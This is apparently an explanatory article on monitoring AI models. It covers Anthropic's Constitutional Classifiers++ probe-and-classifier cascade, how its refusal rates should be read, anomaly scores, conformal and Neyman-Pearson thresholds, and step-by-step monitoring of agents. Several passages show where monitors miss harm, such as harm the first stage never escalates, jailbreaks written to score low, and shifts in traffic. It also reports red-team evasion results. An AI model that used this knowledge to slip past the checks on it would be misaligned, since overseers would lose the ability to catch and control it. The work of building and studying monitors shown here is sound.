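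A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier model because it only adds a weighted sum of activations that the monitored model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly one twenty-thousandth of what the 4-billion-parameter classifier needs.

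Probes can also learn from little data. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to predict a model's behaviour from its activations on the prompt, before it had produced any output. For 83% of a set of malicious and harmless prompts, their probe made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were right. Accuracy was lower for long outputs, which is a reason to keep scoring while the model writes. Building a probe requires access to the activations, and each new model needs its own probe.

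| Kind of score | Training data | Cost per token | Can it score output as it appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | Typically thousands of labelled examples or more | A full pass through the classifier (8 billion operations for 4 billion parameters) | Yes, if trained on unfinished text |
| Prompted language model | None, or a few examples in the prompt | A full pass through a usually larger model, plus any written reasoning | Only through repeated calls |
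| Probe | Often under 1,000 labelled examples, sometimes far more | A weighted sum (377,000 operations for a 27-billion-parameter model) | Yes, at every token |

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Real examples of such requests are scarce, so the training data are synthetic. Sharma and colleagues developed this method for the first generation of the system. The developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describes permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. The developers add translations,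 paraphrases and model-written attempts to evade the classifier, along with harmless text from contractors. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

The first generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the output together with the input that produced it. The exchange classifier was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute, so they added the probe and a two-stage design to reduce the compute needed.

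At each token *t*, the probe calculates

*z*ₜ = *v* · *h*ₜ + *b*,

where *h*ₜ is a list of the model's activations from all its layers, and *v* and *b* are learned. During training, the probe averages *z*ₜ over the latest 16 tokens to give a smoothed score *s*ₜ, so that one odd word can't make a whole exchange look harmful. In use, it replaces the average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

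Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. An ordinary training loss, which penalises wrong predictions equally at every token, would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

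*w*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*s*ᵤ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

In an exchange with three scored tokens whose smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3, the third token receives 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, because the probe scored the third token correctly. The unweighted average would be 2.7, mostly because it penalizes the probe for giving the harmless opening low scores. If the exchange is benign, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 unweighted. The weighting therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system in which a single alarm stops the answer.

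Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break their systems. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, only slightly more than against a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the results worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

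Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to test the average, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The final system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

### Escalating only suspicious traffic

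In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the fine-tuned classifier. The system then uses the combined score to decide whether to refuse. Refusing 5.5% of traffic would be unacceptable, but an unnecessary escalation only uses some extra compute. The probe escalates about 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses.

If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, an earlier version of the system took about 0.43 units. A smaller language model screened everything, using a third of a unit, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which added 0.10. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. This agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange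 classifier, although a newer model and faster software account for roughly a factor of three. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

A two-stage design misses any harm that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 90% of harmful exchanges, the system detects at most 90%, however good the second classifier is. The escalation threshold therefore has to be low enough to include almost all harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade whose second stage is a prompted language model. It uses two thresholds on the probe's score, so that the language model, which takes more compute, judges only the uncertain cases between them.

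### What the measured rates mean

For the earlier versions of the system and the probe tests, Cunningham and colleagues tuned thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, those earlier versions had refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073%. Moving to a different set of conversations lowered the rate by a factor of up to three, but nothing in the method ensured that it would fall rather than rise.

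The final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the system scores live traffic without acting on the results.

The first generation had much higher rates, and its prototype refused about 44% of traffic. For an improved version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that detected the most attacks while staying within limits on false positives in WildChat and a second test set. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Because that is only about 19 conversations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

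Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Little of it seems to come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older two-classifier design. Their two-stage system without a probe had a lower rate than the final system, at 0.036%. The clear gain from adding the probe is that the system needs less compute.

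The researchers also paid people to attack the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions. The two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so the difference could be chance.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, while Anthropic's announcement calls it the refusal rate on *harmless* queries. The two can differ. With base rate π, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the flag rate is

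*r* = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*.

If one query in a million is harmful, nearly all the flags are false and *f* is almost exactly 0.05%. If one in 2,500 is harmful and the system detects 90% of them, those detections account for 0.036 of the 0.05 percentage points flagged, and *f* is only 0.014%. The flag rate is therefore a good estimate of the false-positive rate only if harmful queries are much rarer than flags, which here means well below one query in 2,000. When harm is rare, the flag rate can't understate *f* by much, because *f* never exceeds *r*/(1 − π). Even if 1% of queries were harmful, *f* would be at most 0.0505%.

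Large services can measure such small flag rates precisely. A rate of 0.05% in a million independent conversations means 500 flags, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.046% to 0.054%. In 5,000 conversations, the same system would raise 2.5 flags on average and would have an 8% chance of raising none. Repeated flags from the same users make the estimate less precise. If the 500 flags came from 50 users with ten flags each, there would be only 50 independent events, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.036% to 0.064%.

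With a million benign conversations, the measured false-positive rate is already within a few thousandths of a percentage point of the true rate, so a formal guarantee would add little protection against sampling error. The greater risk is that next month's traffic will be different. If it is, neither the December figure nor a guarantee that assumes exchangeability limits the false-positive rate. Formal guarantees are more useful to a developer with a few hundred or a few thousand benign examples, who could easily measure a low rate by chance.

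### Changing what the classifier should flag

A developer can also reduce false alarms by defining harmful content more narrowly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. A blocked query goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update released that August, for which the company rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced that number, but it would have let through more dangerous requests too, because the old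 classifier had learned to treat ordinary health questions as suspicious.

Developers may deliberately accept more false alarms so that a classifier misses fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and gives its classifiers a "safety margin", which means they block many low-risk and some benign requests. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

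These choices affect what a false-positive guarantee would mean. If the developer labels everything in the safety margin as harmful, blocking those requests doesn't count as a false positive. The monitor could then have a certified false-positive rate of 0.1% and still block requests from most biology students.

### Learning only normal behaviour

All the scores so far require someone to describe the harm in advance, in training examples, a constitution or a prompt. Scores from models trained only on benign cases don't, but they are usually worse at detecting known harms.

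The theory of hypothesis testing explains why. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability of a message *x* among benign messages and *p*₁(*x*) its probability among harmful ones. The odds that *x* is harmful are

P(harmful | *x*) / P(benign | *x*) = [π/(1 − π)] · *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*).

A classifier trained on both benign and harmful messages estimates these odds. The first factor is the same for every message, so the classifier in effect ranks messages by the likelihood ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, which Neyman and Pearson showed is the best ranking. A score trained only on benign messages has no information about *p*₁, so it can only rank messages by how small *p*₀ is. The two rankings agree if harmful messages are equally likely to take any form, which is rarely true.

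An invented example shows the difference.

| Kind of message | Share of benign messages | Share of known harm | Share of a new harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 98.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Laboratory chemistry | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Very unusual | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

With a false-positive limit of 1%, the likelihood ratio flags all the chemistry messages and detects 90% of the known harm, but none of the new harm. The rarity score flags the very unusual messages first, which detects all of the new harm but uses up half the limit. It can then flag only half of the chemistry messages, so it detects 45% of the known harm. If the new harm had looked like everyday messages, both scores would have missed it.

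Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured this tradeoff on six language models. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each model and recorded the model's activations at the end of each response. They then converted each record into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped the safe records into clusters and scored a new case by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features most often active in safe data. They also tested a more elaborate version and several older methods that learn from safe data alone.

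At a false-positive rate of 5%, a probe trained with harmful examples detected 88% to 96% of the harmful cases, depending on the model. The best method without such examples detected 36% to 73%. The area under the ROC curve understates this gap. On Llama 3 8B, the areas were 0.97 and 0.94, but the detection rates were 91% and 46%. The comparison used established collections of harmful content, so it shows what a developer loses by training without harmful examples when the harm is already known. It doesn't measure how much better methods that use only safe examples would do on a harm nobody had anticipated.

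Results also vary greatly with the kind of harm. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) trained a score on about 40,000 safe prompts. The score can also check text during generation with less than 6% overhead. With the threshold set to detect 95% of harmful cases, the false-positive rate was 2% on offensive social-media posts but 88% on BeaverTails, which contains requests for harmful content. A likely reason is that the offensive posts differ from ordinary prompts in style as well as content, while a harmful request can be worded much like a harmless one.

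An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this type to detect questions outside a medical model's specialty, such as a question about COVID-19 for a model trained on eye disease. An alarm is useful there because the model may answer badly, but it doesn't indicate that the user means harm.

When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the training data, false-positive rates ranged from 12% to 92% across the six models. On three of the models, the score ranked harmful cases below harmless ones more often than not. They then adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This reduced false-positive rates to 4.1% or less and made the ranking about as good as that of the probe trained on harmful examples. However, the adjustment requires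 some examples of harm, which the original method was designed to do without.

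## Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Whichever model produces the score, a developer can certify a threshold for it by ranking the scores of benign cases.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the score. This covers the model, its prompt and any averaging or rounding of its output.
2. Collect fresh benign cases that played no part in training the model or choosing its prompt.
3. Score them with the frozen system.
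4. Rank the scores and read off the threshold.
5. Deploy the monitor. After any change to the model or prompt, repeat the process from the start.

A case's score must depend only on the case itself. Hennhöfer and colleagues list several anomaly detectors that fail this condition because they have no fixed scoring function after training, so their conformal p-values are invalid. The benign cases used to set the threshold must also be ones the model has not trained on, because a model usually gives low scores to benign examples from its training data. New benign cases would score higher, and the monitor would raise too many false alarms. If benign data are scarce, a developer can train several models on overlapping parts of the data and score each case with a model that has not seen it. This makes better use of the data, but the guarantees differ between versions of the method and are not equivalent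 to the exact one below.

The way people select the benign cases also matters. If they take only cases that an earlier monitor cleared, the set lacks the odd but harmless cases that score highest, and the threshold will be too low. Harmful cases mislabelled as benign make it too high. If the ten highest-scoring of 999 calibration cases are actually harmful, a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms will fall among their scores, and the monitor will miss many harmful cases. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that labelling errors can make a threshold with a high-probability guarantee higher than necessary, and derives a corrected rule that sets a lower one.

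### The conformal p-value and why it works

Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the scores of *n* benign calibration cases and *s* the score of a new case. The conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when *p* ≤ α. We can see why this limits false alarms by pooling the new case with the *n* calibration cases. The p-value is the share of the *n* + 1 pooled scores that are at least as high as the new score, including the new score itself. An alarm therefore means that at most *k* pooled scores are at least as high as the new one, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.

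At most *k* cases in the pool can have this property. If *k* + 1 cases had it, the lowest-scoring of them would have at least *k* + 1 scores as high as its own, which is a contradiction. When the new case is benign and exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the chance that it sets off an alarm is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α.

The proof holds even when scores are tied. Suppose 30 cases in a pool of 1,000 share the highest score. Each has a p-value of 0.03, so at a 1% target none of them sets off an alarm. The monitor stays within the limit but uses none of the false alarms the target permits.

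Adding 1 to the count matters most when the target false-positive rate is low. Without it, a score above all the calibration scores would have a p-value of zero and would set off an alarm at any target. With 99 calibration cases, 1% of benign cases would set off an alarm this way, even if the developer had set a target of 0.1%.

### An example with 999 benign cases

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, *k* is 10. The monitor raises an alarm if at most nine calibration scores are as high as the new one, so the new score must exceed the tenth-highest calibration score. The inequality must be strict, because an alarm on scores equal to the threshold would flag every case tied with it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that an earlier version of its code used "at least as high as" where the proof requires "higher than", and that the correction happened to change none of its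 test decisions.

If the scores have no ties, the false-positive rate averaged over calibration sets is exactly 10/1,000, or 1%. The rate for a single calibration set exceeds 1% when its tenth-highest score is below the true 99th percentile of benign scores, which means that nine or fewer of its 999 scores are above that percentile. Each score has a 1% chance of being above it, so if the cases are independent, the binomial distribution gives a 46% chance that a calibration set leads to a true rate above 1%.

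More generally, if the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *n* independent scores without ties, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) distribution with mean *r*/(*n* + 1). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the average guarantee fixes only this mean, while the tail of the distribution gives the chance of a calibration set whose true rate is far above it. In the example, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine calibration sets in ten.

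For a 95% high-probability guarantee, the developer chooses a rank at which the chance of a bad calibration set is at most 5%. The sixth-highest score doesn't qualify, because the chance that five or fewer calibration scores exceed the true 99th percentile is 6.7%. The chance of four or fewer is 2.9%, so the developer raises the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. This lowers the average false-positive rate to 0.5%. If benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means three standard deviations apart, the detection rate falls from about 75% to 66%.

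The extra strictness matters less with more data. With 9,999 calibration cases, the 95% rule uses the 84th-highest score and has an average false-positive rate of 0.84%.

### How many benign cases it takes

The strictest threshold that a calibration set can supply is its highest score. This threshold gives a false-positive rate above α if all *n* calibration scores fall below the true (1 − α) quantile, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For the high-probability guarantee, that must be at most δ, so

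*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target false-positive rate | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

With only the minimum number of cases, a monitor detects less than it could with more. With 299 cases and a 1% target, it raises an alarm only when a new score is higher than all 299, so its average false-positive rate is 0.33%, a third of the target.

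With too few calibration cases, the rule should set no threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent benign calibration cases in one of its tests of activation probes on agents. A 10% target for the false-positive rate at 95% confidence requires 29, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its observed false-positive rate was therefore zero, which the paper does not count as a success.

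Independence matters for the high-probability guarantee. The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the high-probability version also depends on the calibration scores settling close to their true distribution as their number grows, which exchangeability alone doesn't ensure. If each user's messages get similar scores, three hundred messages from ten users provide about as much information as ten independent cases, so they may be too few for a 1% target.

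Dividing the cases into groups also raises the number needed. A developer who wants the limit to hold for each language can set a separate threshold from the benign messages in that language. With ten languages, a 1% target and 95% confidence for each, this takes 2,990 cases in total. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the developer can allow each language a failure chance of 0.5%, which raises the total to 5,280. The approach can't extend to every individual input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that when inputs vary continuously, any method with a guarantee for each possible input is as uninformative as a random guess.

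When a threshold is tested on new benign cases, the number of false alarms depends on which cases happened to be in both the calibration set and the test set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the combined distribution, a beta-binomial. In the example with 999 cases and the average guarantee, a test on 1,000 further benign cases gives ten false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Ignoring the variation from the calibration set would give a standard deviation of 3.1. Fifteen false alarms in such a test would therefore be weak evidence that something had gone wrong.

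### Neyman-Pearson classification

The high-probability threshold is the core of Neyman-Pearson classification. The aim is to choose the threshold *t* that minimises

P(score ≤ *t* | harmful) subject to P(score > *t* | benign) ≤ α.

Raising the threshold can only increase the number of misses, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that respects the limit. Since the benign distribution is unknown, Tong and colleagues require the limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. They sort the *n* held-out benign scores from lowest to highest and choose the smallest rank *k* for which

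*v*(*k*) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*, and *v*(*k*) is the probability that at least *k* of the benign scores fall below the true (1 − α) quantile. With 999 cases, the rule gives rank 995 from the bottom, which is again the fifth-highest score.

Tong and colleagues applied this rule to the same simulated data, where about half of the ordinary tuned thresholds had exceeded their 5% limit on false positives. With δ set at 5%, at least 95% of the new thresholds stayed within that limit. The rule uses half of the benign cases to train the score and the other half to set the threshold. All the harmful cases go into training, so adding more of them can improve detection without affecting the false-positive bound.

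Monitors with several severity levels need several thresholds. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for classes ranked by priority, sets these thresholds together and applies the minimum-sample formula to each class.

### Conformal risk control

A developer may want to limit something other than a count of alarms, such as the share of a harmless session's commands that the monitor blocks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to losses of this kind. Let *L*ᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case *i* with threshold λ. The loss must never exceed a maximum *B*, and must never increase when the threshold rises. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

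[*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the new case has the worst possible loss. Suppose the developer could see the new case's real loss and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases was at most α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss would be at most α. Using *B* instead gives the same threshold or a higher one, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

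If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the conformal threshold. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, it allows up to nine false alarms in the calibration set, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The extension also allows losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a session's commands that the monitor blocks. If a monitor blocked one command in a benign session of 100 commands, this loss would be 0.01, while a yes-or-no loss would count the session as a full false alarm.

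The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that violate this condition and come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. The share of alarms that are false can also violate it, since that share can rise or fall as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a stability requirement, which limits how much the chosen threshold may depend on any single case. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the original guarantee and describes a way to improve on any valid rule for choosing the threshold.

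For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Schirmer and colleagues calculate an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold and choose the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the target. In their tests on mathematics problems, this method caught fewer wrong solutions than the version whose guarantee holds on average.

### Bounding missed detections

The same counting can limit the miss rate if the calibration cases are harmful. With *m* harmful cases and a target miss rate β, let *k* be β(*m* + 1) rounded down, and set the threshold just below the *k*-th lowest harmful score. The average miss rate is then at most β.

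Suppose a monitor gives graded scores and is calibrated on 52 harmful cases, the number Anthropic used to measure auto mode's miss rate. To keep the average miss rate at or below 10%, the threshold goes just below the fifth-lowest score. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 10%, it goes just below the second-lowest, which usually causes many more false alarms. Fifty-two cases are too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, which takes at least 59.

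Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this use on medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of a gut polyp's area on average. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781, repeating this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The bound held on average because the calibration and test polyps came from the same pool of images.

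Developers have no such pool for harmful behaviour by AI systems and their users. They can sample benign traffic every day, but their harmful cases come from red-team exercises, synthetic data and incidents that somebody noticed. If noticed incidents have higher scores than unnoticed ones, the threshold will be too high and the real miss rate will exceed the bound. A miss-rate guarantee calibrated on known jailbreaks covers new ones only if they get similar scores, and people who write jailbreaks try to make them score lower.

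A developer who sets limits on both false positives and missed harmful cases may find that no threshold meets both. Suppose the limit on false positives requires a threshold of at least 0.9, and the limit on missed cases requires one of at most 0.6. The developer then needs a better score, or can send every case that scores between 0.6 and 0.9 to a slower check.

### ConformalGuard: a comparison on email

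Bista and colleagues compared a conformal threshold with three common alternatives on 39,935 public emails. They used 26,202 emails for training, 3,742 for validation, 7,991 for testing, and 2,000 legitimate emails for conformal calibration. The test set included 3,911 legitimate emails. The harmful class was 71% ordinary spam and 29% phishing, so the task was closer to filtering unwanted mail than to detecting attacks.

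The three scorers were BERT, which they fine-tuned on the training emails, and two general language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability of phishing. They set a threshold for each scorer in four ways, all with a 1% target. The first was a raw threshold tuned on the validation emails. The second, temperature scaling, adjusts all the probabilities with a single learned number before setting the threshold. The third, isotonic regression, adjusts them with a fitted step function that never decreases. The fourth was the conformal threshold. Each cell gives the false-positive rate and then the detection rate.

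| Scorer | Distinct scores | Raw threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.8%, 99.6% | 1.3%, 99.7% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 1.5%, 88.7% | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept the false-positive rate within 1% for all three scorers, while each alternative exceeded 1% for at least one scorer. The calibration and test emails had the same mix of sources. If their sources differed, the false-positive rate could exceed the target even with a conformal threshold.

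The two recalibration methods changed nothing for Claude and GPT-4o, because both methods preserve the order of the scores and neither can separate emails that share a score. GPT-4o gives so few distinct scores that its false-positive rate jumps from 0.1% at one threshold to 1.5% at the next. To stay within a 1% target, the conformal rule has to use the first threshold, which misses almost half of the harmful emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this scorer for that target.

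### What caused the fourfold overshoot

The validation set was large enough to rule out the looser threshold even without a finite-sample guarantee. Bista and colleagues nevertheless present Claude's drop from 4.0% to 0.8% as an advantage of such a guarantee over a threshold tuned on validation data.

If a threshold has a true false-positive rate of 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should set off an alarm. A rule that allows 1% accepts the threshold only if 17 or fewer do, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. The problem was visible in the calibration emails. When Bista and colleagues relaxed the conformal target from 1% to 5%, Claude's results did not change. The rule must therefore have rejected the looser threshold even at 5%, so at least 100 of the 2,000 calibration emails would have set off an alarm there.

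The treatment of ties is a more likely cause. Suppose 0.8% of legitimate emails score above some value and another 3.2% score exactly that value. The 99th percentile of the legitimate scores is then the tied value. A monitor that raises an alarm only above this value has a false-positive rate of 0.8%, and one that also raises an alarm at this value has a rate of 4.0%. Those are the two rates in the table. Bista and colleagues say they chose the raw threshold to keep the validation rate within 1%, but a correct rule of that kind could hardly have chosen a threshold with a rate of 4.0%. A percentile threshold that also raises an alarm on ties would easily produce that rate, and they do set the thresholds for temperature scaling and isotonic regression at a validation percentile.

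GPT-4o shows the same pattern, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one side of the tied value and 1.5% on the other. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o because a threshold with a true rate of 1.5% has about a 4% chance of passing a 1% check on 1,705 emails.

If ties are the cause, most of the advantage credited to conformal calibration on Claude comes from one comparison sign. A tuned threshold that counted tied emails as alarms and kept the validation rate within 1% would have had about an 85% chance of matching the conformal threshold, with the same 0.8% false-positive rate and the same loss of detection, without needing a theorem. Otherwise it would have been stricter. Conformal calibration deserves credit for handling ties safely by construction, since this error is easy to make and hard to notice. But the result is poor evidence that validation data of this size are too noisy for setting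 a 1% threshold. Running the raw threshold again with the strict comparison would settle whether ties are the cause.

BERT's scores are nearly continuous, which allows a fairer comparison, and the two methods hardly differ on them. Without ties, the raw rule sets the threshold at the 18th-highest of 1,705 validation scores, for an average false-positive rate of 1.06%. The conformal rule sets it at the 20th-highest of 2,000 calibration scores, for an average of 1.00%. The difference is about five false alarms per 10,000 emails when 2% are phishing. The observed reduction was 25 per 10,000, but the choice of validation and calibration emails alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 33, so another pair of samples could easily have favoured the raw threshold. The published interval of 10 to 43 reflects only the choice of test emails. Isotonic regression's 1.3% may be another effect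 of ties, because its step function gives many emails the same value.

### Getting more from a coarse score

Developers can make coarse scores finer by asking the model several times and averaging the answers. Bista and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with some randomness in its output. A single run gave 33 distinct scores, but the conformal threshold detected only 28.5% of harmful emails, about half as many as with the ten-valued deterministic score. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised the detection rate to 73.2%. The false-positive rate was 0.5% in both cases. Extra values help little if they are mostly noise, and averaging reduces the noise as well as adding values. Averaging three runs triples the number of model calls, and the developer must fix the number of runs before calibrating.

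Another remedy is to break ties at random. If *G* calibration scores are higher than the new score and *E* are equal to it, the randomised p-value is

*p* = [*G* + *U*(*E* + 1)] / (*n* + 1),

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose *n* is 1,999, *G* is 3 and *E* is 59. The ordinary p-value is 63/2,000, or 0.0315, so at a 1% target the monitor never flags an email with this score. The randomised p-value lies between 0.0015 and 0.0315, and the monitor flags 28% of such emails. This uses the full allowance of false alarms.

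For GPT-4o, random tie-breaking raised detection from 56.4% to 80.0%, with an average false-positive rate of 1.1% on the test emails. However, 17.2% of decisions depended on the random number, and two runs with different random numbers disagreed on 7.0% of emails. It is hard to explain to users or reviewers why a monitor blocked one email but delivered an identical one, so Bista and colleagues keep the deterministic rule for decisions that people have to act on.

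### Four levels of action

Bista and colleagues use the p-value to choose between four responses. Each limit caps the share of legitimate emails that receive a given response or a stricter one.

| p-value | Response | Limit for legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Clear automatically | None |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Escalate to a specialist | 1% |
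| 0.005 or below | Block automatically, reversibly | 0.5% |

The limit for analyst review is loose. In the example of 50,000 emails a day, 49,500 of them legitimate, it allows 4,950 legitimate emails a day to reach an analyst or a stricter response. BERT comes close to that limit, with a false-positive rate of 9.7% at the 0.10 cut-off. About nine in ten of the emails it did not clear would be legitimate. A team that can review fewer emails would have to lower the first cut-off. With BERT, it would still miss few harmful emails, since a cut-off of 0.01 detects 99.5% of them.

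Coarse scores can also leave a level unused. GPT-4o's results are identical at every target from 0.1% to 1%, so any email with a p-value low enough for specialist review would be blocked automatically instead.

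## Watching a conversation or task as it unfolds

A threshold is easiest to certify when each case has one score, but an agent's task produces a new score after every step. If the monitor waits for the last step, stopping the task will no longer help. However, checking after every step gives each harmless task many chances to set off a false alarm.

### Why repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate

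Suppose a warning sign, such as a command that opens a file of passwords, appears on 10% of benign steps and 40% of harmful ones, independently from step to step. After each step, the monitor counts the signs so far and raises an alarm if the chance of a benign task producing at least that many is 5% or less. It therefore raises an alarm if the second sign comes by step 3, the third by step 8, the fourth by step 14 or the fifth by step 20. Each check alone has a false-positive rate below 5%, but a benign 20-step task has a 9% chance of setting off an alarm.

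The chance of a false alarm keeps growing with the length of the task. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that someone who recomputes an ordinary p-value after every observation, and stops when it falls below the limit, will typically reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Checking only the newest step's score doesn't help, because the chance of a false alarm at each step also accumulates over the task.

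### Calibrating on the highest score in each task

A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm during a task if and only if the task's highest score exceeds the threshold. The developer can therefore record the highest score in each benign calibration task and apply the usual rules to these maxima to set the threshold. In use, the monitor compares each new score with the threshold and can stop the task as soon as a score exceeds it. The scores within a task may depend on one another in any way, because each calibration task contributes only its highest score.

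The false-alarm limit applies to the mix of tasks in the calibration set, and a long task is more likely to trigger a false alarm than a short one. If each benign step independently has a 0.02% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 10-step task has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm and a 200-step task has a chance of almost 4%. A company that starts giving its agents longer tasks will see more false alarms than it planned for.

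The highest score also reflects only the worst step. About 88% of benign 20-step tasks contain at least one warning sign, so finding one is weak evidence of harm. The number of signs is far more informative, since a benign task of this length averages two and a harmful one averages eight.

### Accumulating evidence step by step

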